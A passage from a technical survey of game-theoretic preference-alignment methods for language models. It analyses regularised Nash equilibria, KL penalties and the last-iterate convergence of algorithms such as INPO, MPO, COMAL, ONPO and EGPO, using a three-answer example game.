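$$\pi_\tau(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi_\tau)/\tau}. \tag{2}$$

The unknown policy appears on both sides, so this is a fixed-point equation and not a recipe. It does yield a useful identity. Take logarithms, average over answers drawn from any policy $\pi$, do the same with answers drawn from $\pi_\tau$, and subtract. The normaliser cancels, and

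$$P(\pi\succ\pi_\tau)-\tfrac12 = \tau\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\tau) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]. \tag{3}$$

Identity (3) explains why training on the regularised game converges, how far the result is from a true equilibrium, and why moving the reference helps.

### Why the policy stops cycling

Let $w_t(y)$ again be the win rate of answer $y$ against the current policy, and define a penalised win rate

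$$r_t(y) = w_t(y) - \tau\log\frac{\pi^t(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

An answer that the policy already gives more often than the reference does loses some of its win rate, and an answer that the policy has neglected gets a bonus. Running MWU on $r_t$ gives

$$\pi^{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi^t(y)\,e^{\eta r_t(y)} \;=\; \pi^t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta w_t(y)}, \tag{4}$$

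where $\propto$ means equal up to the normaliser. On a logarithmic scale, each step moves the policy a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the way back to the reference and then applies the usual MWU factor.

Equation (1), the bookkeeping identity for MWU, holds for $r_t$ as well as for $w_t$. Combined with (3), it becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\pi^t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\pi^{t+1}) = \eta\tau\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\pi^t)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^t\|\pi_\tau)\Big] - d_t,$$

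$$d_t = \log\sum_y\pi^t(y)\,e^{\eta r_t(y)} - \eta\sum_y\pi^t(y)\,r_t(y).$$

The drift $d_t$ is the same kind of term that drives plain MWU outwards. It is never negative and is roughly $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of $r_t$. The pull is proportional to $\eta$ and the drift to $\eta^2$, so with a small enough step the pull is larger than the drift. Both are zero at $\pi_\tau$, where equation (2) makes $r_t$ the same for every answer.

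Liu and colleagues turn this into a rate. If $\eta \le \tau/(\tau^2+\tfrac12)$ and training starts from the reference, then after $k$ steps

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi^{k+1}) \le \Big(1-\frac{\eta\tau}{2}\Big)^{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The proof bounds the drift by how much the win rates can change in one policy step, and the step-size condition makes that bound smaller than the pull towards the reference.

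An example in the three-answer game uses $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ as both the reference and the starting policy, with $\tau=0.5$ and $\eta=2/3$, the largest step size the theorem allows. In the first step the pull is 0.0112 and the drift is 0.0020, so the KL to $\pi_\tau$ falls from 0.0172 to 0.0080. The second step reduces it to 0.0037. The theorem guarantees that each step multiplies the KL by at most 0.83, and in these two steps the actual factor is about 0.46.

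Close to the limit, each step in this game multiplies the KL by about $(1-\eta\tau)^2 + 0.04\,\eta^2$. Without a penalty ($\tau = 0$), this factor is above 1 for every step size, so plain MWU spirals outward. With a penalty, it is below 1 as long as $\eta$ is not too large.

### What the penalty costs

To see which opponents beat the regularised equilibrium, let $\pi$ in (3) be the policy that always gives answer $y$:

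$$P(y\succ\pi_\tau) - \tfrac12 = \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi_\tau(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

The answers that beat $\pi_\tau$ are those whose probability training has raised by more than the average, and the penalty keeps it from rising further. The right side is zero for every answer only if $\pi_\tau=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. So if the reference gives every answer positive probability, the regularised equilibrium is an equilibrium of the original game only when the reference already was one.

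The penalty preserves the guarantee against the reference policy, but not against other policies. Setting $\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in (3) shows that $\pi_\tau$ beats the reference by a margin of $\tau$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between them, which gives a win rate of 51.7% in the example.

With $\tau=0.5$, the limit is about $(0.18, 0.43, 0.39)$. Always answering $c$ beats it about 62% of the time, a gap of 0.24, which is only slightly smaller than the starting policy's 0.28. Lowering $\tau$ reduces the bias but slows convergence.

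| $\tau$ | regularised equilibrium | best opponent's win rate | largest $\eta$ in the theorem | steps guaranteed to cut the KL tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.18, 0.43, 0.39) | 62% | 0.67 | 13 |
| 0.1 | (0.27, 0.28, 0.45) | 53% | 0.20 | 234 |
| 0.01 | (0.36, 0.27, 0.37) | 50.5% | 0.02 | about 23,000 |

For small $\tau$ the number of guaranteed steps grows like $1/\tau^2$, while the bias shrinks only in proportion to $\tau$.

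Identity (3) also implies that the gap of $\pi_\tau$ is at most $2\tau D$, because no opponent's KL from the reference exceeds $D=\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is now the smallest probability that the reference gives to any answer. For the 200-token answer with $D=139$, this bound is informative only when $\tau$ is below 0.0036. At that value, the theorem guarantees a tenfold reduction in the KL only after about 180,000 exact updates. The true bias may be far smaller than the bound, but checking this requires knowing the best opponent.

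Researchers disagree about whether the bias is a defect. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues treat it as one, because the regularised equilibrium no longer wins at least half the time against every rival. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, see the penalty as a safeguard, because the preference model, like the reward model in RLHF, may be accurate only on answers like those of the reference policy. The choice between these views depends on how far one trusts the preference model on other answers. If its predictions there are mostly noise, an exact equilibrium of the game it defines has little value.

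### Nash-MD, online IPO and INPO

Update (4) needs the win rates of all answers and a normaliser, so a language model can only approximate it. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 approximate it in different ways.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}^t(y) \;\propto\; \pi^t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},$$

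and then takes an MWU step from it, $\pi^{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}^t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}^t)}$. This is update (4) except that the opponent is the mixture and not the current policy. The change has a small side effect. With a constant $\eta$, the update comes to rest where the exponent in (2) contains the win rate against the mixture, which is slightly off the regularised equilibrium. Exact convergence therefore needs a shrinking step, and Wang and colleagues classify Nash-MD's last-iterate rate as sublinear.

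The mixture is also hard to sample from, because its normaliser is a sum over all answers. A trainer can instead mix the two models' next-token probabilities, but that generally produces a different distribution over whole answers.

Online IPO, which Calandriello and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the mixture. It uses the IPO loss with a fixed reference in the log-ratio and draws both answers from the policy in training:

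$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

With opponents drawn from a policy $\mu$, the minimiser of this loss is $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\mu)/\tau}$, by the same calculation as for iterative IPO. Online IPO samples answers from the policy being trained, so $\mu=\pi$ and any fixed point of training satisfies equation (2), the condition for the regularised equilibrium. Iterative IPO instead resets the reference after every round, which reproduces plain MWU.

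It matters here that the trainer samples new answers frequently. A trainer that samples from $\pi^t$, minimises the loss completely, and repeats is applying update (4) with $\eta=1/\tau$, which violates the theorem's condition for every $\tau$. In the three-answer game, this procedure still converges at $\tau=0.5$. At $\tau=0.1$ it overshoots, and near the regularised equilibrium the KL grows about fourfold per round.

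Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), by Zhang and colleagues (2024), is a pairwise loss whose minimum is update (4) itself, for any $\eta$ and $\tau$. With $\ell(y)=\log\pi(y)-\log\pi^t(y)$ for the change in this round and $m(y)=\log\pi^t(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the distance already travelled, the loss is

$$\Big(\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l) + \eta\tau\,\big(m(y_w)-m(y_l)\big) - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2.$$

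Without the middle term, this is iterative IPO. The middle term lowers the target for a winner that the policy has already made more likely and raises it for one that the policy has made less likely. INPO only requires drawing pairs from the current policy, having them judged, and computing their probabilities under two frozen models. It does not sample from a mixture or estimate a win rate. Like iterative IPO, it matches the exact update only if the two answers are independent draws from $\pi^t$. With exact minimisation, the linear rate applies to INPO directly.

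### Penalties other than the usual KL

All of these methods use reverse KL, the KL divergence averaged over the trained policy's own answers. To try other divergences, Tang and colleagues proposed regularised self-play policy optimisation (RSPO). It keeps the squared loss of SPPO, with its constant in place of the normaliser, and adds a term $\lambda R(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $R$ can be any of several measures of distance and $\lambda$ is its weight.

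The choice of $R$ changes how a win rate turns into a probability at the regularised equilibrium. Write $w(y)$ for the win rate of $y$ against that equilibrium and $C$ for a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The condition for a best reply then gives:

| penalty | regularised equilibrium |
|---|---|
| reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\tau}$ |
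| forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | $\pi(y)=\tau\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,/\,(C-w(y))$ |
| $\chi^2$, $\sum_y(\pi-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,(w(y)-C)/2\tau$, or 0 if this is negative |

With a $\chi^2$ penalty, the policy can drop a weak answer altogether. Forward KL prevents this because it becomes infinite when the policy gives zero probability to an answer that the reference gives.

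Tang and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence to the regularised equilibrium under two conditions. The step size must not exceed the penalty coefficient, and $R$ must curve at least as strongly as the negative entropy $\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ everywhere. Reverse KL has exactly the required curvature. Forward KL violates the second condition, as they acknowledge, when probability shifts between two answers that are both more likely than under the reference. This matters because training is meant to make some answers more likely. By the same calculation, the form of $\chi^2$ in the table fails the condition for answers whose probability has dropped below half of its reference value. The theorem therefore covers reverse KL but leaves the newer penalties largely without a guarantee, though a penalty that fails the condition may still converge.

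Like the policy-gradient argument for SPPO, the proof assumes that the answers come from the policy being trained. Tang and colleagues take a single optimiser update per batch, which keeps them close to this assumption. Forward KL requires a further approximation because it is an average over the reference's answers, but the samples come from the current policy. Tang and colleagues therefore reweight the samples by the ratio of the two probabilities and clip the weights for stability. In their language-model runs, a mixture of forward and reverse KL did best on one base model and reverse KL alone did best on the others.

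### Moving the reference

Shrinking $\tau$ removes the bias but also removes the pull. There is another way. The bias disappears when the reference is itself an equilibrium, so one can solve the regularised game, make the solution the new reference, and solve again, with $\tau$ fixed throughout. Write $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^n$ for the reference in round $n$. Equation (2) then reads

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{n+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{n}(y)\,e^{P(y\,\succ\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{n+1})/\tau}.$$

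This update looks like one step of MWU with step size $1/\tau$, except that it scores each answer by its win rate against the new policy instead of the old one. Finding the new policy therefore means solving a game. Researchers in optimisation call such an update implicit and the overall scheme a proximal-point method, which dates from the 1970s. Perolat and colleagues used the same idea in 2022 in an AI system for the board game Stratego.

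That index decides whether the policy spirals outwards or inwards. Let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium of the original game and put it into (3), with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^n$ as the reference and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{n+1}$ as the solution. An equilibrium wins at least half the time against anyone, so the left side is not negative, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{n+1}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{n}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{n+1}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{n}).$$

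The KL to the equilibrium never rises, whatever $\tau$ is, and it falls strictly whenever the reference moves.

In the three-answer game with $\tau=0.5$, the KL from the equilibrium $(4/11,3/11,4/11)$ falls from 0.122 to 0.105 in the first round and to 0.089 in the second, whereas the MWU step from the same starting point raised it to 0.127. With $\tau=0.1$, it falls to 0.021 in one round. Near the equilibrium, an MWU step of size $1/\tau$ multiplies the KL by $1+0.044/\tau^2$, and an implicit step divides it by the same factor.

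A smaller $\tau$ gives more progress per round, so the reference needs to change fewer times, but each regularised game takes more steps to solve.

### Magnetic preference optimisation

Wang and colleagues build magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) on magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm that Sokota and colleagues published in 2022. Each step solves

$$\pi^{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; P(\pi\succ\pi^t) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\eta'}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^t).$$

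The last term is the usual MWU penalty for moving away from the current policy, and the middle term pulls the policy towards the reference, also called the magnet. Solving for the maximum gives update (4) with $\eta=\eta'/(1+\eta'\tau)$, so magnetic mirror descent and INPO are the same algorithm when the steps are exact.

Sokota and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the KL to $\pi_\tau$ by at most $1/(1+\eta'\tau)$, which equals $1-\eta\tau$, provided that $\eta'\le\tau/L^2$. The constant $L$ limits how fast the win rates can change with the policy. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, we can take $L=\tfrac12$ if we measure a change in policy by the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The condition then becomes $\eta\le\tau/(\tau^2+\tfrac14)$, which allows larger steps than the theorem of Liu and colleagues and so gives a faster guaranteed rate.

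This rate applies to a single regularised game. For the sequence of games, Wang and colleagues prove that the exact regularised equilibria, each serving as the reference for the next game, converge to an equilibrium of the original game, but their theorem gives no rate. Their proof of the key lemma reverses the arguments of the KL divergence used to define the game, but the inequality above implies the lemma for the game as defined.

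Because a trainer cannot tell when a regularised game is solved, they also analyse a version that replaces the reference after a fixed number of steps, $T_k$. Over each interval, the KL divergence to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $(1+\eta'\tau)^{-T_k}$. However, their proof that the whole sequence converges lets $T_k$ go to infinity, which again amounts to solving the regularised games exactly in the limit.

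An appendix gives the rate for the original game, which is much slower. After $N$ changes of reference, the duality gap is $O(1/\sqrt N)$, provided the accuracy inside each interval improves with $N$. The proof uses squared Euclidean distance instead of KL, so strictly it covers a different penalty from the one in MPO. The abstract's statement that MPO "attains a linear convergence rate" is therefore true of the inner loop, which converges to the biased equilibrium. The outer loop can also converge linearly in particular games, such as the three-answer game.

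The algorithm that Wang and colleagues ran differs from the one they analysed in a way that matters more. In each step it samples one answer from the current policy and one from the frozen reference, and it rewards the first with the preference model's estimated probability that the first is preferred to the second. Every $T_k$ steps it replaces both the reference and the opponent with the current policy. This saves memory because the same frozen model serves as both, so the trainer stores only one extra model.

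But if the opponent stays frozen during an interval, so does each answer's win rate. The interval then solves an RLHF problem with a fixed reward instead of a game, and its solution is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\,\succ\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})/\tau}.$$

This is one step of plain MWU with step size $1/\tau$. Ending the interval early gives a smaller MWU step, never an implicit one. With exact updates, MPO as implemented therefore has the average-iterate guarantee of MWU, but its last policy spirals outwards when preferences cycle. At $\tau=0.2$, one of the settings that Wang and colleagues used, each interval would roughly double the KL near the equilibrium of the three-answer game, while a true solution of the regularised game would halve it. Drawing the opponent's answers from the current policy would fix this without storing another model.

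Exact equivalence between updates is also a poor guide to how a network trains. Wang and colleagues tried a variant, MPO-RT, that puts the KL penalty in the reward instead of the loss. The exact updates are the same, but MPO-RT did clearly worse on their benchmarks.

### COMAL

COMAL, the convergent meta-algorithm of Liu and colleagues, is the moving-reference scheme stated in full:

1. Start with the supervised fine-tuned model as both the policy and the reference.
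2. Solve the regularised game for that reference, for instance by running INPO for a number of rounds.
3. Make the solution the new reference and go back to step 2.

They call it a meta-algorithm because step 2 can use any method that solves the regularised game. INPO draws both answers from the current policy, so the inner loop solves a game rather than optimising against a fixed opponent, and the update remains implicit. The coefficient $\tau$ may change from round to round and need not shrink, since the KL divergence to the equilibrium cannot rise for any value of $\tau$.

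Their main theorem is that the policies converge to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof starts from the inequality for the moving reference. The drops in KL add up to no more than the initial KL, so the distance between successive references goes to zero. The policies lie in a bounded set, so some subsequence converges, and its limit must solve the regularised game whose reference is that limit. The bias formula shows that this limit is an equilibrium of the original game. The KL to this equilibrium also never rises, and it goes to zero along the subsequence, so the whole sequence converges. Like Wang and colleagues' main theorem, the theorem gives no convergence rate.

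The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every answer that the starting model can produce. This is a strong assumption for a language model, because the model gives some tiny probability to almost any string, including nonsense, and no equilibrium contains an answer that loses to an equilibrium policy more than half the time. The theorem also doesn't cover games in which one answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues describe the assumption as mild, and it is weaker than the bounded log-ratios that the analyses of DNO and INPO assume.

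The assumption seems to be a limitation of the proof more than of the method. The inequality used to show that the KL falls does not need it, and the corresponding theorem for MPO omits it. For example, if the better of two answers wins 70% of the time and $\tau=0.1$, each change of reference multiplies the policy's odds of choosing it by $e^2$, about 7.4, so the policy converges quickly to an equilibrium that excludes the other answer.

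Liu and colleagues also show that COMAL still converges when each round is solved inexactly, provided the KL error in round $t$ is at most a constant divided by $t^4$. They believe this result is new. Because the inner loop converges linearly, the number of inner steps in principle only needs to grow like $\log t$. However, the constant shrinks exponentially in $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the rarest answer under the equilibrium. For the three-answer game, the guarantee requires an error below about $10^{-24}$ in the first round.

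### The three-answer game in simulation

Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods on this game from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, with $\eta=0.3$ for all and $\tau=0.1$ for INPO and COMAL. In one set of runs the methods had the exact win rates, and in another they could only query the preference model about sampled pairs, with enough samples per round to keep the noise small.

| method | behaviour of the last policy |
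|---|---|
| iterative DPO | cycles between near-deterministic policies |
| iterative IPO | cycles, like exact MWU |
| SPPO | cycles, very like MWU |
| INPO | converges, but not to the equilibrium |
| COMAL | converges to the equilibrium, $(4/11, 3/11, 4/11)$ |

The exact analysis predicts most of this. At $\eta=0.3$, exact MWU, and with it iterative IPO, circles the equilibrium about once every 100 steps, while its KL doubles about every 180. INPO should stop at the regularised equilibrium, which equation (2) puts at about $(0.27, 0.28, 0.45)$ for $\tau=0.1$ and which loses to $c$ 53% of the time. The step size of 0.3 exceeds the 0.196 allowed by the INPO theorem, but the looser condition for magnetic mirror descent permits 0.385, so theory still predicts convergence.

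Iterative DPO is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that each round jumps to a near-deterministic policy, but it seems more likely that the policy spirals out to the corners over many rounds and then moves between them. Exact rounds do make such jumps when $\beta$ is small. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, however, $\eta=0.3$ corresponds to $\beta\approx3.3$, at which an exact round moves the policy about as far as an MWU step of size 1.2.

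COMAL changed its reference 200 times, with 25 INPO steps between changes. Those 25 steps reduce the KL to each regularised equilibrium only about fourfold, far short of the accuracy required by the theorem on inexact solutions. They were still enough, because in a linear approximation near the equilibrium, 25 steps and a change of reference together reduce the KL to that equilibrium by roughly a quarter, so errors left over from one round do not accumulate. The later, published version of Liu and colleagues' paper adds tests on two language models, in which COMAL won more than 56% of comparisons against every other method.

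## Optimistic and extragradient updates, and the rates compared

Moving the reference makes the policy spiral inwards because each new reference depends on win rates against itself, but finding each new reference requires solving a whole game. Optimistic and extragradient methods instead estimate the win rates that the next policy will face and update the policy using that estimate. This damps the cycling without a penalty, so it avoids the bias that a penalty introduces.

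### Stepping against the next policy

An extragradient step, an idea from 1976, has two halves. The trainer takes an ordinary MWU step to a trial policy $\tilde\pi$ and measures each answer's win rate against it, $\tilde w(y) = P(y\succ\tilde\pi)$. It then returns to $\pi^t$ and takes the real step with those win rates:

$$\tilde\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi^t(y)\,e^{\eta w_t(y)}, \qquad \pi^{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi^t(y)\,e^{\eta\tilde w(y)}. \tag{5}$$

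To see the effect, take an equilibrium $\pi^*$ that gives every answer positive probability. It scores exactly one half against the trial policy, so equation (1) becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi^{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi^t) = \log\sum_y\pi^t(y)\,e^{\eta\tilde w(y)} - \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

Under MWU the exponents averaged exactly $\eta/2$, and the curvature of the exponential made the right side positive. Here the exponents average less than $\eta/2$, because the trial policy beats the current one. For small steps the average is $\eta^2 V$ below $\eta/2$, where $V$ is the variance of the win rates, and the curvature adds only $\eta^2V/2$. The KL therefore falls by about $\eta^2V/2$, the same amount an MWU step would have raised it.

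In the three-answer game, starting from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ with $\eta=1$, the extragradient step lowers the KL from 0.122 to 0.117, whereas the MWU step raised it. MWU moves along the tangent of its circle and so ends slightly outside it. Extragradient instead uses the direction measured one step ahead, which points slightly inwards.

### OMWU and ONPO

Extragradient needs two rounds of judging per update. Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) needs one, because it reuses the last win rates it measured as its prediction of the next. It keeps a base policy $\hat\pi^t$ alongside the policy $\pi^t$ that generates answers:

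$$\pi^t(y)\;\propto\;\hat\pi^t(y)\,e^{\eta w_{t-1}(y)}, \qquad \hat\pi^{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\hat\pi^t(y)\,e^{\eta w_t(y)}. \tag{6}$$

Eliminating the base policy gives $\pi^{t+1}(y)\propto\pi^t(y)\,e^{\eta(2w_t(y)-w_{t-1}(y))}$. This update counts the newest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones, which extrapolates the trend by one step. Popov published the version with ordinary gradients in 1980. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium of the three-answer game at $\eta=1$, OMWU reduces the KL by 4.6% per step, whereas MWU increases it by 4.4%.

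*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies update (6) to language models as optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO). In each round, the trainer samples pairs from $\pi^t$ and has them judged once. It then fits two policies to the same verdicts, first the new base policy and then $\pi^{t+1}$. Both fits minimise the iterative IPO loss, each with its own base policy in the log-ratio.

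The average policy of ONPO has a gap of order $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for MWU. The regret of an optimistic method grows only with its prediction errors. In self-play, the win rates change only when the policy changes, and the regret bound contains a negative term for policy changes that cancels the prediction errors.

Zhang and colleagues give the bound as $4\sqrt D/T$ with $\eta=\min(\tfrac12,\sqrt D)$, which cannot hold when $D$ is large. Suppose $b$ always beats $a$, and the starting policy gives $b$ a probability of $e^{-D}$. At $\eta=\tfrac12$ the odds of $b$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/4}$ per round, so $b$ needs $4D$ rounds to become as likely as $a$. Until then, almost every policy in the average answers $a$, and the gap is close to 1. With $D=139$, $b$ needs 556 rounds, but the stated bound limits the gap to 0.12 after only 400. Their regret argument does give $4D/T$ once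 $D$ exceeds one quarter, which is consistent with the example.

With the corrected constant, the faster rate gives a tighter bound than MWU's only after about $8D$ rounds, which is 13 rounds in the three-answer game and over 1,100 for the 200-token answer. In the three-answer game, 65 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, where MWU needs 322. Zhang and colleagues point out that language-model training often uses about three rounds, few enough that the mixture could be deployed, but neither bound guarantees anything about such a model after three rounds.

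### EGPO

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply the look-ahead to the regularised game. Both halves of their step use update (4):

$$\tilde\pi\;\propto\;(\pi^t)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta w_t}, \qquad \pi^{t+1}\;\propto\;(\pi^t)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta\tilde w}.$$

The penalty and the look-ahead now damp the rotation together. Near the equilibrium of the three-answer game, the look-ahead changes the second term of regularised MWU's per-step factor, $(1-\eta\tau)^2+0.04\,\eta^2$, to roughly $-0.04\,\eta^2$. This change matters only when $\tau$ is small, which fits the simulations of Zhou and colleagues, where EGPO's lead over regularised MWU was largest at the smallest coefficient, 0.01, and nearly vanished at larger ones.

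They prove that the KL to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per step if $\eta\le 1/(\tau+2n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of possible answers. The theorem also covers noisy win rates, which the analyses of most rival methods leave out. Noise of scale $\sigma$ leaves the rate unchanged but adds at most $4\sigma^2\log(3n)/\tau$ to the KL. This term is large for the small values of $\tau$ that reduce the bias. With ten answers, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\tau=0.01$, it is 13.6, while a uniform starting policy has a KL of at most 2.3.

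To solve the original game to within a target gap $\delta$, they set $\tau=\delta/(4\log n)$ and start from a uniform reference. The gap then falls below $\delta$ after about $1/(\eta\delta)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, and stays there.

### One gradient step instead of an inner loop

ONPO, INPO and SPPO define each new policy as the minimum of a loss, so a trainer has to run an inner optimisation in every round and usually stops it early. Zhou and colleagues show that EGPO can avoid this. Consider an IPO-type loss in which a pair $y,y'$ comes uniformly from all answers and a separate policy $\mu$ supplies the opponents:

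$$\mathcal L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\Big(\ell(y)-\ell(y') - \tfrac1\tau\big(P(y\succ\mu)-P(y'\succ\mu)\big)\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Store the policy as a table of numbers $\theta(y)$ with $\pi(y)\propto e^{\theta(y)}$. The derivative with respect to $\theta(y)$ is

$$\frac4n\Big(\theta(y)-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\tfrac1\tau P(y\succ\mu)\Big) + \text{constant},$$

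and the constant has no effect on the policy. A single gradient step of size $\eta\tau n/4$ therefore gives

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta\tau)\,\theta + \eta\tau\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta\,P(\cdot\succ\mu),$$

which is update (4) exactly. With $\mu=\pi^t$ this is the first half of EGPO, and with $\mu=\tilde\pi$ it is the second. Chen and colleagues obtain OMWU from the same loss by using the current base policy as the reference, so that the first term vanishes. The opponents are then the previous generating policy for one step and the current one for the other. The trainer needs no exact win rates, because verdicts on $y$ and $y'$ against one answer drawn from $\mu$ give the right gradient on average.

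The equivalence holds for a tabular policy, where each answer has its own parameter. A neural network shares parameters between answers, so a gradient step on one answer changes others too. The loss also needs pairs drawn uniformly from all possible answers, which for text would nearly all be gibberish. Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the current model at a high temperature, limited to the ten most likely tokens at each position. The step size also grows with $n$, so the exact value is unusable for text.

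### The linear rate of OMWU

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, first proved that OMWU's final policy converges, provided the equilibrium is unique. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, proved a linear rate under the same condition. Preference games can fail this condition, because ties between answers can give them many equilibria. Daskalakis and Panageas note that almost every zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium, but that doesn't imply the same for preference games, which are a vanishing fraction of zero-sum games.

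Chen and colleagues replace uniqueness with full support, the condition in COMAL's theorem that some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability. Three constants describe the game. $L$ is the largest margin above one half in any comparison. $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that training approaches. $C$ is the smallest ratio, over all policies, between the largest margin by which any answer beats or loses to the policy and the policy's distance from equilibrium. If $\eta L<\tfrac12$, then for ordinary step sizes there is a burn-in of order

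$$T_0 \sim \frac{K^3(\eta L)^2n^2}{C^4\varepsilon^6},$$

where $K$ is the initial KL. After that the KL is at most $\varepsilon\,e^{-c\,\eta^2\varepsilon^3C^2(t-T_0)}$, with $c$ an unspecified constant.

The rate of Wei and colleagues has $n^{-3/\varepsilon}$ where the new rate has $\varepsilon^3$. The new factor is about 3,600 times larger for the three-answer game, where $\varepsilon=3/11$. For ten equally likely answers, it is $10^{-3}$ rather than $10^{-30}$. The improvement comes from analysing the policy near the edge of the policy space. An answer that has little probability but beats the current policy gains probability exponentially fast, so the policy cannot stay near the edge for exponentially long.

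The bound is still loose, as Chen and colleagues say. Starting from $(0.2,0.5,0.3)$, the KL is already below $\varepsilon$, the threshold at which the burn-in ends. With $c=1$ and $\eta=1$, the theorem's bound is about 1,500 steps for each tenfold reduction, while the linear approximation gives 50.

Full support is a demanding condition because it requires a mixture against which every answer wins exactly half the time. If the margins are independent draws from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero, no game with an even number of answers has a full-support equilibrium. With an odd number $n$, one game in $2^{n-1}$ does, which is a quarter of games with three answers and about one in a million with 21.

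Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, removes both the full-support and uniqueness conditions. For any constant step size with $\eta L<\tfrac13$, the final policy converges to an equilibrium from any start that gives every answer positive probability. The theorem covers games in which one answer beats all the others, but gives no rate. The proof was difficult because a gradient method slows down only near an equilibrium, whereas OMWU also slows down near the edge of the probability simplex, where multiplying a tiny probability barely changes the policy. Orabona found the argument for the edge with help from ChatGPT 5.5.

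### How slow the last policy can be

No rate for OMWU can hold uniformly over all games of a given size. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* with a two-player game in which each player has two options. At equilibrium the first player uses the second option with probability about $d$, which can be arbitrarily small.

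Early in the run, the first player moves almost entirely to the first option. The second player then gains only $d$ per round by changing course, so the change takes about $1/d$ rounds. The first option outscores the second throughout, and because OMWU depends on the total of all past scores, that option builds up a lead of order $1/d$. When the second player passes its equilibrium, the first player should switch, but it needs another $1/d$ rounds to erase the lead, and the second player overshoots in the meantime. After that many rounds, the duality gap is still a constant independent of $d$.

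Optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), the optimistic method with ordinary gradients, avoids this problem because it projects back onto valid probabilities at each step, which discards any lead beyond the boundary. Its last policy has a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$, with constants that depend only on the size of the game and its payoffs. The projection is impractical for a language model because the model produces probabilities through a softmax.

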